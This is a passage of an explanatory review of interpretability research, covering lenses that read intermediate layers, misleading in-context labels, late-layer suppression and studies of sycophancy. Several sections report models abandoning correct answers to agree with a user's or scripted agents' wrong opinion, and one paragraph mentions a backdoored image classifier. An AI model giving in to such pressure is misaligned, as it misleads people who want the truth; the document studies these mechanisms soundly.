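The top token changes from 21 to 42 to 49, and each number is correct for its stage of the calculation. If we tracked only the top token, we might mistake these steps for two revisions of the answer. If we tracked only 49, we would see a late rise.

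An intermediate step can still lower the rank of an answer that the model has partly computed. If the answer, 49, ranks second at some layer and the intermediate value 42 then overtakes it, 49 drops to third, even if its own logit has risen. A single number lowers the answer by only one place, but a concept can lower it further because related words often rise too. When Sonnet 4.5 had processed only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also ranked "whale", "fish" and "ocean" highly. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that around 25 of the directions the lens assigns to tokens are typically active at once in the middle layers. Competition from intermediate concepts could therefore plausibly explain a fall of a few dozen places, but a fall of several thousand would be much harder to explain this way.

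### Three lenses on the same question

The choice of lens affects whether these steps are visible. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a question for which Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars before answering "red". The table gives the top tokens.

| Lens | Layers 38 to about 58 | Higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
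| Tuned lens | "red" | "red" |

The tuned lens gives the final answer from layer 38 onwards, well before either of the other lenses. "Mars" still appeared in its readings at some layers, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens gives the answer early because it is trained to predict the output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for the same reason two years earlier. They expected that training it to match a Chinese output would "optimize away" any English step.

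In a larger comparison, the researchers used six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and larger on several other tasks, such as arithmetic and questions in other languages. The tuned lens did worst, and found almost nothing in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

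These tests favor the Jacobian lens because the researchers chose concepts that differed from the model's predicted output, and a lens trained to predict that output will do badly on them. The ranking reversed when they tested how well each lens matched the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens at most depths.

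In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix hardly changed the vector. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant term, which is the same for every text, so the improvement depended very little on the input. If the same is true of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the tuned lens's early-layer predictions of common words such as "the" may reflect word frequencies more than the network's processing.

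### Does the model use these concepts?

A lens might find "spider" in a vector even if the model made no use of it. To check whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the vector lay along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts while the model was running and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer to the question about the animal that spins webs changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

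Across 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded less often.

The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. The reviewer invited by Anthropic found this convincing for Claude. But in the reviewer's own tests on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so the steps may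 not always be distinct.

A model can also use the same concept to answer different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a model answering questions about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. After researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's middle layers, it answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

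Results across other categories were less consistent. Swaps gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries, but in none of 48 for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that differ from those the lens finds. So although the numbers in the arithmetic problem appeared in the right order under the lens, that alone does not show that the model calculates with those directions. The activation patching is stronger evidence in the arithmetic case.

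A swap also provides evidence on whether models think in English. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), Sonnet 4.5 answers "大" (big), and the lens ranks the English words "big" and "bigger" highly in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to "长" (long), so the model uses the directions that the lens labels with English words. Those directions could still represent concepts that are merely closest to English words, as Wendler and colleagues proposed. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the lens's output, which fits their idea that the model stores the output language separately from the concept.

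Many tasks don't seem to depend on such concepts. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions that the lens found at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on judging a text's sentiment barely changed, and most next-token predictions on ordinary text were affected much less than those on two-step questions. Intermediate concepts are therefore a good explanation for changes in the top token when a question requires several steps, but a weaker one for changes in the ordinary Wikipedia text in which Balogh counted lost predictions.

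### What the averaging favours

The average that defines the Jacobian lens can differ greatly from the Jacobian of any single text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared the two in four open models and found that the average did not resemble the individual cases. They then worked out which directions survive averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one, the size of the lens's response is

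$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final layer. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ measures how consistent it is across texts. Both range from 0 to 1.

The lens can respond more strongly to a direction with a small, consistent effect than to one with a large effect that changes sign between texts. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit in every text. A direction that always raises the logit by 0.5 has an average effect of 0.5, so the lens responds to it more strongly.

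Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something whose effect stays steady across positions, and word type as an example of something whose effect changes quickly. The Jacobian lens will therefore tend to find topics and miss information that matters only for the next word or two. It may also miss a concept that the model uses in very different ways in different texts. A token's rank under the lens could fall from one layer to the next because the corresponding concept's later effects have become less consistent, although the concept is still in the vector.

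In the four open models, the directions the lens favoured had larger and more consistent effects than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues' theory explains what the lens selects, but they take no position on whether these directions form a "global workspace". Gurnee and colleagues borrow that term from a theory of human consciousness for a small store of information that many processes can use. A direction can have large, consistent effects without belonging to such a store.

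In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the lens as an average of the readings expected at future positions. They find that the near future and a few concepts dominate this average. On this view, the lens's output is a kind of forecast spread over several upcoming positions. Ostrow and colleagues object that part of the mathematics assumes the vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that transformer vectors do not.

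### Why a Jacobian-lens rank is not a forecast of the next token

An answer that ranks 40th at a middle layer under the logit lens would score below 39 other tokens if the model stopped there and applied its final steps. The same rank under the Jacobian lens means that the layer's vector promotes 39 other tokens more strongly, now or later, on average across many texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the same distinction, saying that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens describes how a vector influences the model's outputs. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) follows the interpretation of the lens's inventors and describes the top tokens as those the model is "poised to verbalize".

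A word may rank high even when the model is not moving towards saying it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 descriptions that pointed to a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was asked for a different country, the same kind of removal made it about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer. At those layers, the model seems to use the concept to avoid saying the word. At layers 75 to 92, removing the direction made the model less likely to say "France" in either task.

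The failed replication on GPT-2 looks less damaging because the Jacobian lens was a poor predictor of the next token in Claude too. In the same tests, the lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because a lens that includes later positions should have an advantage there. Although GPT-2 is a small, old model, this result suggests that the lens's success on Claude may not carry over to every model.

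The lens also ranks only single tokens. A concept such as "photosynthesis", which spans several tokens in Claude's vocabulary, appears at best as the fragment "phot". A poor rank can therefore mean that the concept is absent, that the averaging has hidden it, or that the vocabulary has no single token for it. The invited reviewer considers the lens more useful for suggesting what a model might be computing than for confirming it.

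For these reasons, we can't just replace the middle-layer ranks in a logit-lens trajectory with ranks from the Jacobian lens. The two lenses agree at the last layer, so the curve would end in the right place, but it would measure one thing in the middle and another at the end. If an answer ranked 40th at a middle layer and 1st at the last, part of the apparent rise might come only from the change in what the rank measures.

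## Why does misleading context overturn a right answer in late layers?

False worked examples in a prompt can make a model's final layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. For example, a prompt might label several happy film reviews "negative" and several unhappy ones "positive", then end with a new review to label. In some models, predictions from the middle layers match the true label more often than predictions from the final layers do. The early leader here is the correct answer, unlike in a calculation, where an early leader such as 21 was only a step towards the answer. Researchers call this loss of a correct answer "overthinking", a term from work on image recognition.

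### Overthinking in image classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers at different depths to networks that recognise objects in photographs. They say a network overthinks an image if one of these internal classifiers already gives the right class. This happened for up to about 95 per cent of images. Usually it only wasted computation, because the final answer was also right. But in up to about half of a network's errors, an internal classifier had been right. They call this the destructive effect.

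The figure of one half is probably too high, because an error counts if any of the six classifiers was right, and some will be right by luck. It is also measured image by image, whereas studies of language models usually compare layers' accuracy over a whole set of questions. By that stricter measure, on a dataset with 200 classes, only one of the four networks overthought when the researchers trained only the internal classifiers and left the network itself unchanged.

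Kaya and colleagues also tested a network with a backdoor, which makes it misclassify any image containing a certain trigger. Stopping early raised its accuracy on such images from 12 to 84 per cent. This is the closest parallel to a misleading prompt, since something in the input pulls the late layers away from the right answer.

"Overthinking" can also mean writing too much, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes studies in which accuracy rises with the length of the written reasoning, then peaks and declines. That decline happens over many output tokens, whereas the reversals discussed here happen between the layers that produce a single token.

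### Examples with the wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied the idea to language models that learn from examples in the prompt. They used 14 text-classification datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. Each prompt gave up to 40 labelled examples and then a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or permuted so that every example of a class carried the same wrong label. The researchers tested 11 models and read the predictions at each layer with the logit lens.

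Models often favor one label whatever the question. If a model gives "True" a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on every question, it will always answer "True", even if it gives higher probabilities when "True" is right. Halawi and colleagues therefore measured calibrated accuracy. With two labels, this compares a label's probability with its own median across the dataset, so a probability of 0.85 might count as "True" and 0.65 as "False". Calibrated accuracy measures how well a layer separates the classes, and it can fall without any change in the top token. Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers were noisier and on some datasets no better than guessing, but overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

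Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels were correct. When the labels were permuted, it followed a similar course through the early layers, then declined. The paper marks this divergence with a "critical layer", the layer at which the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the critical layer fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

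The researchers then removed all the layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. In separate tests, they removed only the attention or only the MLPs in those layers. The table gives the average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets, in per cent.

| Model and labels | Full model | Late layers removed | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
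| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Removing GPT-J's late layers raised its accuracy with permuted labels by about ten percentage points, so on average those layers turned at least one question in ten from right to wrong. Removing only the late attention had nearly the same effect, while removing only the late MLPs did almost nothing. This makes sense if the harm comes from the examples, because only attention can bring information from the examples to the position where the model answers.

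Overturned right answers account for only part of the accuracy lost to misleading context. By layer 16, GPT-J was already 16 points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones, which is more than half the final gap of 28 points. So on many questions the false examples probably kept the model from ever reaching the right answer.

The evidence from GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, is much weaker. Removing its late layers raised accuracy by 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5, and removing only the late attention slightly lowered it. A different cut-off, after layer 27, beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two artificial ones), but this count includes any improvement, however small. The effect depends on the wording of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats with GPT-J on a set of film reviews. Accuracy rose and then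 fell with ten of them, but four did not show this pattern, and with one the model did badly even when the labels were correct.

Basis mismatch could in principle distort these curves, but Belrose and colleagues found the same fall with the tuned lens in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works badly. On SICK, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, calibrated accuracy with false examples peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of all three models, then fell to chance at the last layer. The peak is stronger evidence because the tuned lens biases early predictions towards the final output, but it is modest, since guessing among three labels gives 0.33.

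### Heads that copy the wrong label

Each layer's attention has several parallel heads, each with its own way of selecting which earlier positions to read. Some, called induction heads, continue repetitions. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text, they raise the score of "B" when "A" appears again. Halawi and colleagues looked for similar heads that work with classes of things instead of exact words.

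One of their artificial tasks is to sort words into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. Suppose the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", then asks about "beet". A false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and raises the score of the label it finds there, which is "sport". To find such heads, the researchers gave each one a score. If $a_i$ is the attention that a head pays to the label of example $i$, and there are $K$ possible labels, the score is

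$$\sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of the other vegetables and a total of 0.2 on the labels of sports and animals, it scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equally common classes scores zero. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

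The researchers took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total, and set their output to zero. The gap in accuracy between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9 per cent on average across the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with permuted labels and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers chose the heads using only the vegetable task, so the heads must do something that also applies to film reviews and news articles.

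More than half of the gap remained, so these five heads are only part of the mechanism. On the vegetable task, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than removing five. The paper also notes that heads may not normally output anything like zero, so setting their outputs to zero could damage the model in other ways and hide part of the benefit.

These heads can lower the right answer's rank without lowering its score, by raising the score of a wrong answer. When Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the outputs of the five heads, the heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's on average, compared with about zero for random heads. The size of this difference means little, because the lens rescales each head's output as if it were the whole residual stream, but the heads clearly promote the wrong label over the right one.

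The copying may come late because it depends on comparing examples. The model's earlier layers have to identify which texts are similar before a head can copy their label. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model does not encode whether each example is correct until after the critical layers, though they did not test this directly.

### When every example has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a simpler kind of misleading prompt, in which all eight examples carry the same label, such as "cat", and the question describes something else, such as an animal that barks and fetches sticks. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters answered at most 12 per cent of these questions correctly. With four "cat" and four "dog" examples, they scored between 51 and 86 per cent.

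In the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B, logit lens predictions at layers 9 to 11 ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly 100 per cent of the questions, even though every example gave "cat". By layer 14, they did so on none. Liu concludes that the model first computes the right answer and then overrides it.

Accuracy also fell with the balanced prompts, from close to 100 per cent at layers 9 to 11 to 49 per cent at the end, so about half of the fall occurs without one-sided labels. The middle layers may also not have computed the answer at all. Liu scored only questions whose right answer was "dog", so a layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" for every description would score 100 per cent. Such a bias could explain why both kinds of prompt reach nearly 100 per cent, although Liu is right that the lens can't explain why they diverge, because it is the same for both. The reverse test, with "dog" examples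 and descriptions of cats, would help at the middle layers, but Liu reports it only for the models' final outputs.

Liu checked the mechanism with activation patching, replacing the attention output in some layers on a one-sided prompt with the output from a balanced prompt with the same question. In Pythia-1B, doing this in three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the 0.44 it had with the balanced prompt. In Llama, patching five layers recovered 89 per cent of the difference. This is good evidence that attention carries the effect of the labels, but weaker evidence for a late override, because three of Llama's five layers were 7, 9 and 10, and the lens still favoured "dog" after them.

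Copying may start earlier here than in Halawi's experiments because the task is easier. If every example is labeled "cat", a head can copy the label without identifying which examples resemble the question. In Llama, the lens's predictions for the two kinds of prompt had begun to differ by layer 3.

In another test, the labels were a random mix of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these words a combined 42 to 67 per cent of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain this, since there is no single wrong label to copy. But several heads that copy from different examples, or one head that spreads its attention over many, would also divide the probability among the nonsense words. The result shows that the copying doesn't depend on a consistent rule.

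Placing one correct example just before the question raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, while placing it at the start of the prompt made no difference. Removing the attention heads that seemed most responsible for the error in Pythia-1B didn't restore the right answer, which suggests that other heads can cause the same error.

### Pressure from users and other agents

False opinions, like false examples, can mislead a model. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. The suggested answer was always wrong, but seven models chose it 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

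Without the user's opinion, Llama-3.1-8B started to prefer the right answer between about layers 16 and 19. With the opinion, it moved towards the user's answer over the same layers and never developed a strong preference for the right one. The title suggests that the model reaches the right answer and then gives it up, which these curves don't show. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the opinion as preventing the preference from forming. Their patching experiment can't show when the opinion has this effect, because in Llama they replaced the activations only at the last layer, 32, where the model has already settled on its answer.

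Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for an earlier cause. They kept only science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens gave each of the four options a probability close to 25 per cent until layer 16. After that, the probability of the user's answer rose sharply, and on average the right answer never took the lead.

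Activation patching gave a different estimate of the layer at which the opinion reaches the last position. The researchers replaced the vector at that position with the vector from a run without the opinion, one layer at a time. This began to restore the right answer from about layer 12, so by then the original vector already contained something that would change the answer. In a control that used prompts with no opinion in which the right answer had a different letter, patching had almost no effect until layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't read.

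A small set of heads in those earlier layers carries the user's opinion. Removing them from Llama eliminated most of the agreement with the user and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. These are not ordinary copying heads, because mostly the same ones were involved when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element.

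The mechanism changes if the user only asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the others encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. This is closer to overturning a right answer, but the model has already written that answer in the conversation, so the heads could be reading it from the text.

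*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether models that give in to a wrong answer still hold on to what they knew. Each question had an unstated intermediate step, as in "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" After a model had answered "Madrid", three scripted agents all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. Ni and Zou then used the Jacobian lens to look for "Spain", which nobody had mentioned. For models that gave in, the table shows how much more often the original country, city or university ranked in the top 100 than an unrelated one did, at layers chosen in advance.

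| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from a version in which the model had no access to its first answer. The intermediate step was still there, so the model can't simply have inferred it from "Madrid". Strengthening the direction for the original intermediate step sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models (in up to 41 per cent of cases for the smaller one, against 8 per cent for an unrelated direction), but not in Gemma or Llama. The Jacobian lens's advantage also depends on the top-100 cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the two lenses did about equally well on the larger Qwen model, and the logit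 lens did slightly better on Gemma.

These results concern a step towards the right answer, and a model can represent "Spain" without ranking "Madrid" first at any layer. But they show that a model can output a wrong answer while still computing what it needs for the right one. Ni and Zou had first tried to read the answer itself, as a multiple-choice letter. To test the method, they told a model to report a given letter regardless of its own answer. At the layer they had chosen, the letter of the model's own answer never ranked first in 1,000 cases. So when a lens does not show the right answer under social pressure, as in the two studies of user opinions, the model may still represent it in some other form.

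### Is it a malfunction?

Someone who writes 40 examples that all call happy reviews "negative" may want the model to use the labels that way, so the late layers may be right to follow them, even though the word "overthinking" implies a mistake. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flips the labels in its examples and marks a model right if it gives the flipped label. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) does the same with a task about following directions, so a model that keeps to the ordinary meaning of "Yes" and "No" fails. If we scored Halawi's experiments this way, much of the late fall in accuracy would count as an improvement.

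GPT-J partly follows the false rule. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the permuted label about twice as often with 40 false examples as with none, so it wasn't just making more random errors. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a task where the model learns from examples to add one to every sum, and relates the heads that apply this rule to false induction heads. The same kind of head may therefore help when a prompt defines a new task but hurt when the prompt contains errors.

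However, models use the meanings of the label words. With "Positive" and "Negative" as labels, the middle layers did better than chance. When Halawi and colleagues replaced these words with "A" and "B", stopping early still gave better accuracy than running the full model, but no better than chance. The early layers have no basis for favoring either letter, and the late layers then learn the reversed rule from the examples. Accuracy therefore falls from chance to below chance without the model losing a right answer. A fall in accuracy is evidence of a lost right answer only if it starts above chance.

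Small models may follow neither the examples nor the ordinary meaning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models given reversed examples chose the reversed label for 51.6 per cent of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6 per cent in another, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two labels.

Accuracy also fell in the late layers when the labels were random, even though these prompts contain no rule to follow. GPT-J ended 15 points below its score with correct labels. Even this drop may not be an error. If the labels so far have been random, the next one will probably be random too, so a model trained to predict text should spread its probability over all the labels. Similarly, in Liu's prompts, eight "cat" labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be "cat". Liu objects that no Bayesian reasoner would work out the right answer and then discard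 it. But a reasoner who considered the description first and the labels afterwards could do so, just as the whale's home in the sea made "mammal" less likely.

Whether the late layers' change is an error therefore depends on what we want from the model. The change is often correct if the goal is to predict the rest of a document, but it is harmful if the goal is to classify texts truthfully, and stopping early would sometimes help. The case for calling it an error is strongest when a user asks a factual question and offers a mistaken guess, because the user presumably wants the truth. But in those experiments, lens readings at the middle layers don't show the right answer ahead, and the user's opinion has its effect before any answer appears.

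## Do late layers push down answers that earlier layers favoured?

The false induction heads that Halawi and colleagues found displace the right answer by raising a wrong answer's score. Late layers can also lower an answer's own score, and researchers have found attention heads and neurons that do this in many models. But the best-understood ones mostly lower the scores of wrong answers, or lower the right answer's score by too little to change the top prediction.

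### How a component lowers a score

Every attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and so does every neuron, which is a single unit of an MLP. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by a number (its activation) that depends on the input. If a component adds the vector $v$, and $u_t$ is the unembedding's row for token $t$, then the token's logit changes by

$$\Delta z_t = u_t \cdot v$$

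Ignoring the final normalisation, a component lowers a token's score if the dot product of its output with the token's unembedding vector is negative. This counts as suppression if earlier layers had raised that score.

Suppose a model has read "All's fair in love and", and the vector in its residual stream is (4, 3). The unembedding row for "love" is (1, 0) and the row for "war" is (0, 1), so their logits are 4 and 3. If these are the only tokens, "love" leads with a probability of 0.73. A late attention head then adds (−2, 0) to the vector, which lowers the logit for "love" to 2 and leaves the logit for "war" at 3. Now "war" leads with a probability of 0.73.

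Here the suppression corrects a mistake. If the text had continued with "love", the same vector would have made a correct prediction wrong.

### Heads that write against the right name

The first well-known example came from a study of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences in which one person hands something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word here should be "Mary". Across all the sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time.

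To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, this sharply reduced the right name's lead. These "name mover" heads attend to a name and raise its score. For two other heads, in the last two layers, the replacement increased the lead. These "negative name movers" also attend to a name, but lower its score. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' output, the name was among the top five tokens 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

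GPT-2 Small has two late attention heads that lower the right name's score on a task the model almost always gets right, but by too little to change the top prediction. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake produces a high training loss.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that one of these heads does much the same thing on ordinary text. It is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer (both numbers count from 0). Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which lets "war" become the top prediction.

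They checked the last two steps using the model's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten that fall most. For 95.7 per cent, predicting a token makes the head attend to that same token more strongly than to any other. They then disabled everything the head does except these two steps, and 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output remained. But on real prompts, its attention also depends on parts of the vector outside the predicted token's row, which they could not fully explain.

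McDougall and colleagues also looked at text where removing the head did the most harm. About 80 per cent of the cases they sampled were copy suppression. In one, the text so far was "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the model was about to predict "Adobe" again. The head made "Adobe" less likely, which made the correct next word, "passwords", more likely.

Copy suppression makes a prediction trajectory rise and then fall, because the head lowers a token that already ranks high. When that token is wrong, the right answer's rank improves. But the head also lowers repeated words that are right. McDougall and colleagues were surprised to find that it made predictions worse at almost as many positions as it improved them, although it helps on average. They measured harm by the loss, so we can't tell how often the right word lost first place.

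They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models.

### Neurons near the output

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for suppression in MLPs. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. Some neurons, which they called prediction neurons, raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and hardly affect the rest. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

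In five copies of GPT-2 Medium that started training from different random weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and then suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a set of tokens such as years, are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set than when it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that prediction and suppression neurons together give a better estimate than either would alone. If so, late layers regularly lower the right answer. A neuron that lowers every year equally can drop the right year below "the", but it can't change the order of the years.

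*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended these counts to Microsoft's Phi models and proposed that language models work in four stages. The model first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into predictions. In the last stage, "residual sharpening", it removes features and candidates that are no longer useful. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 per cent of the way through the network, and suppression neurons in the final layers.

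In some Pythia models, logit-lens predictions became less certain, not sharper, in the last few layers, which suggests that late suppression can also reduce confidence in the leading token. The neuron counts are indirect evidence because they come from the weights and don't measure how active each neuron is on a given prompt. Lad and colleagues warn that their averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

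*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found similar patterns in models that run some of their layers repeatedly, as Huginn does. In most of these models, these neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once.

### Changing confidence without changing rank

Some late neurons reduce the model's confidence without favouring any token over another. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these "entropy neurons" work. (Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability.)

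Suppose the vector in the "love" and "war" example has a third number, which the unembedding multiplies by zero, and the final normalisation rescales every vector to length 5. The vector (4, 3, 0) already has length 5, so the logits are still 4 and 3. If a neuron then adds (0, 0, 12), the vector becomes (4, 3, 12), which has length 13. The normalisation shrinks every number to 5/13 of its size, so the logits fall to 1.54 and 1.15. The probability of "love" drops from 0.73 to 0.59, but it still ranks first.

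Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activation, both with the normalisation free to adjust and with it held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference to the effect of changing random neurons, but removed much of the effect of changing entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2.

One of these neurons, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, is especially active when a passage repeats and the model can predict it very confidently. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation during the repetition at its average from before the repetition, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been making the model less certain. Lower certainty slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents the very large loss that comes from being confidently wrong.

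They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons can change the ranking because they shift common tokens relative to rare ones.

| Component | What it lowers | Can it change rank? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppressing head | A predicted token that appeared earlier | Yes |
| Suppression neuron | A set of related tokens | Yes, relative to tokens outside the set |
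| Token-frequency neuron | Common tokens or rare ones | Yes, between common and rare tokens |
| Entropy neuron | The gaps between all logits | Hardly at all |

If the right answer's probability falls in the last layers but its rank doesn't, entropy neurons may be the cause. They are a poor explanation for a large fall in rank.

### Do models know the right letter count?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim that late layers suppress right answers. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so the models' accuracy of about a third was no better than guessing.

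But the models did seem to represent the count. The researchers trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, using the vector at the word's last token. At most layers, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on words that were not in their training data.

Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that a model had got wrong and used the logit lens to track the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. They conclude that models often compute the right count, but a few late components then suppress it.

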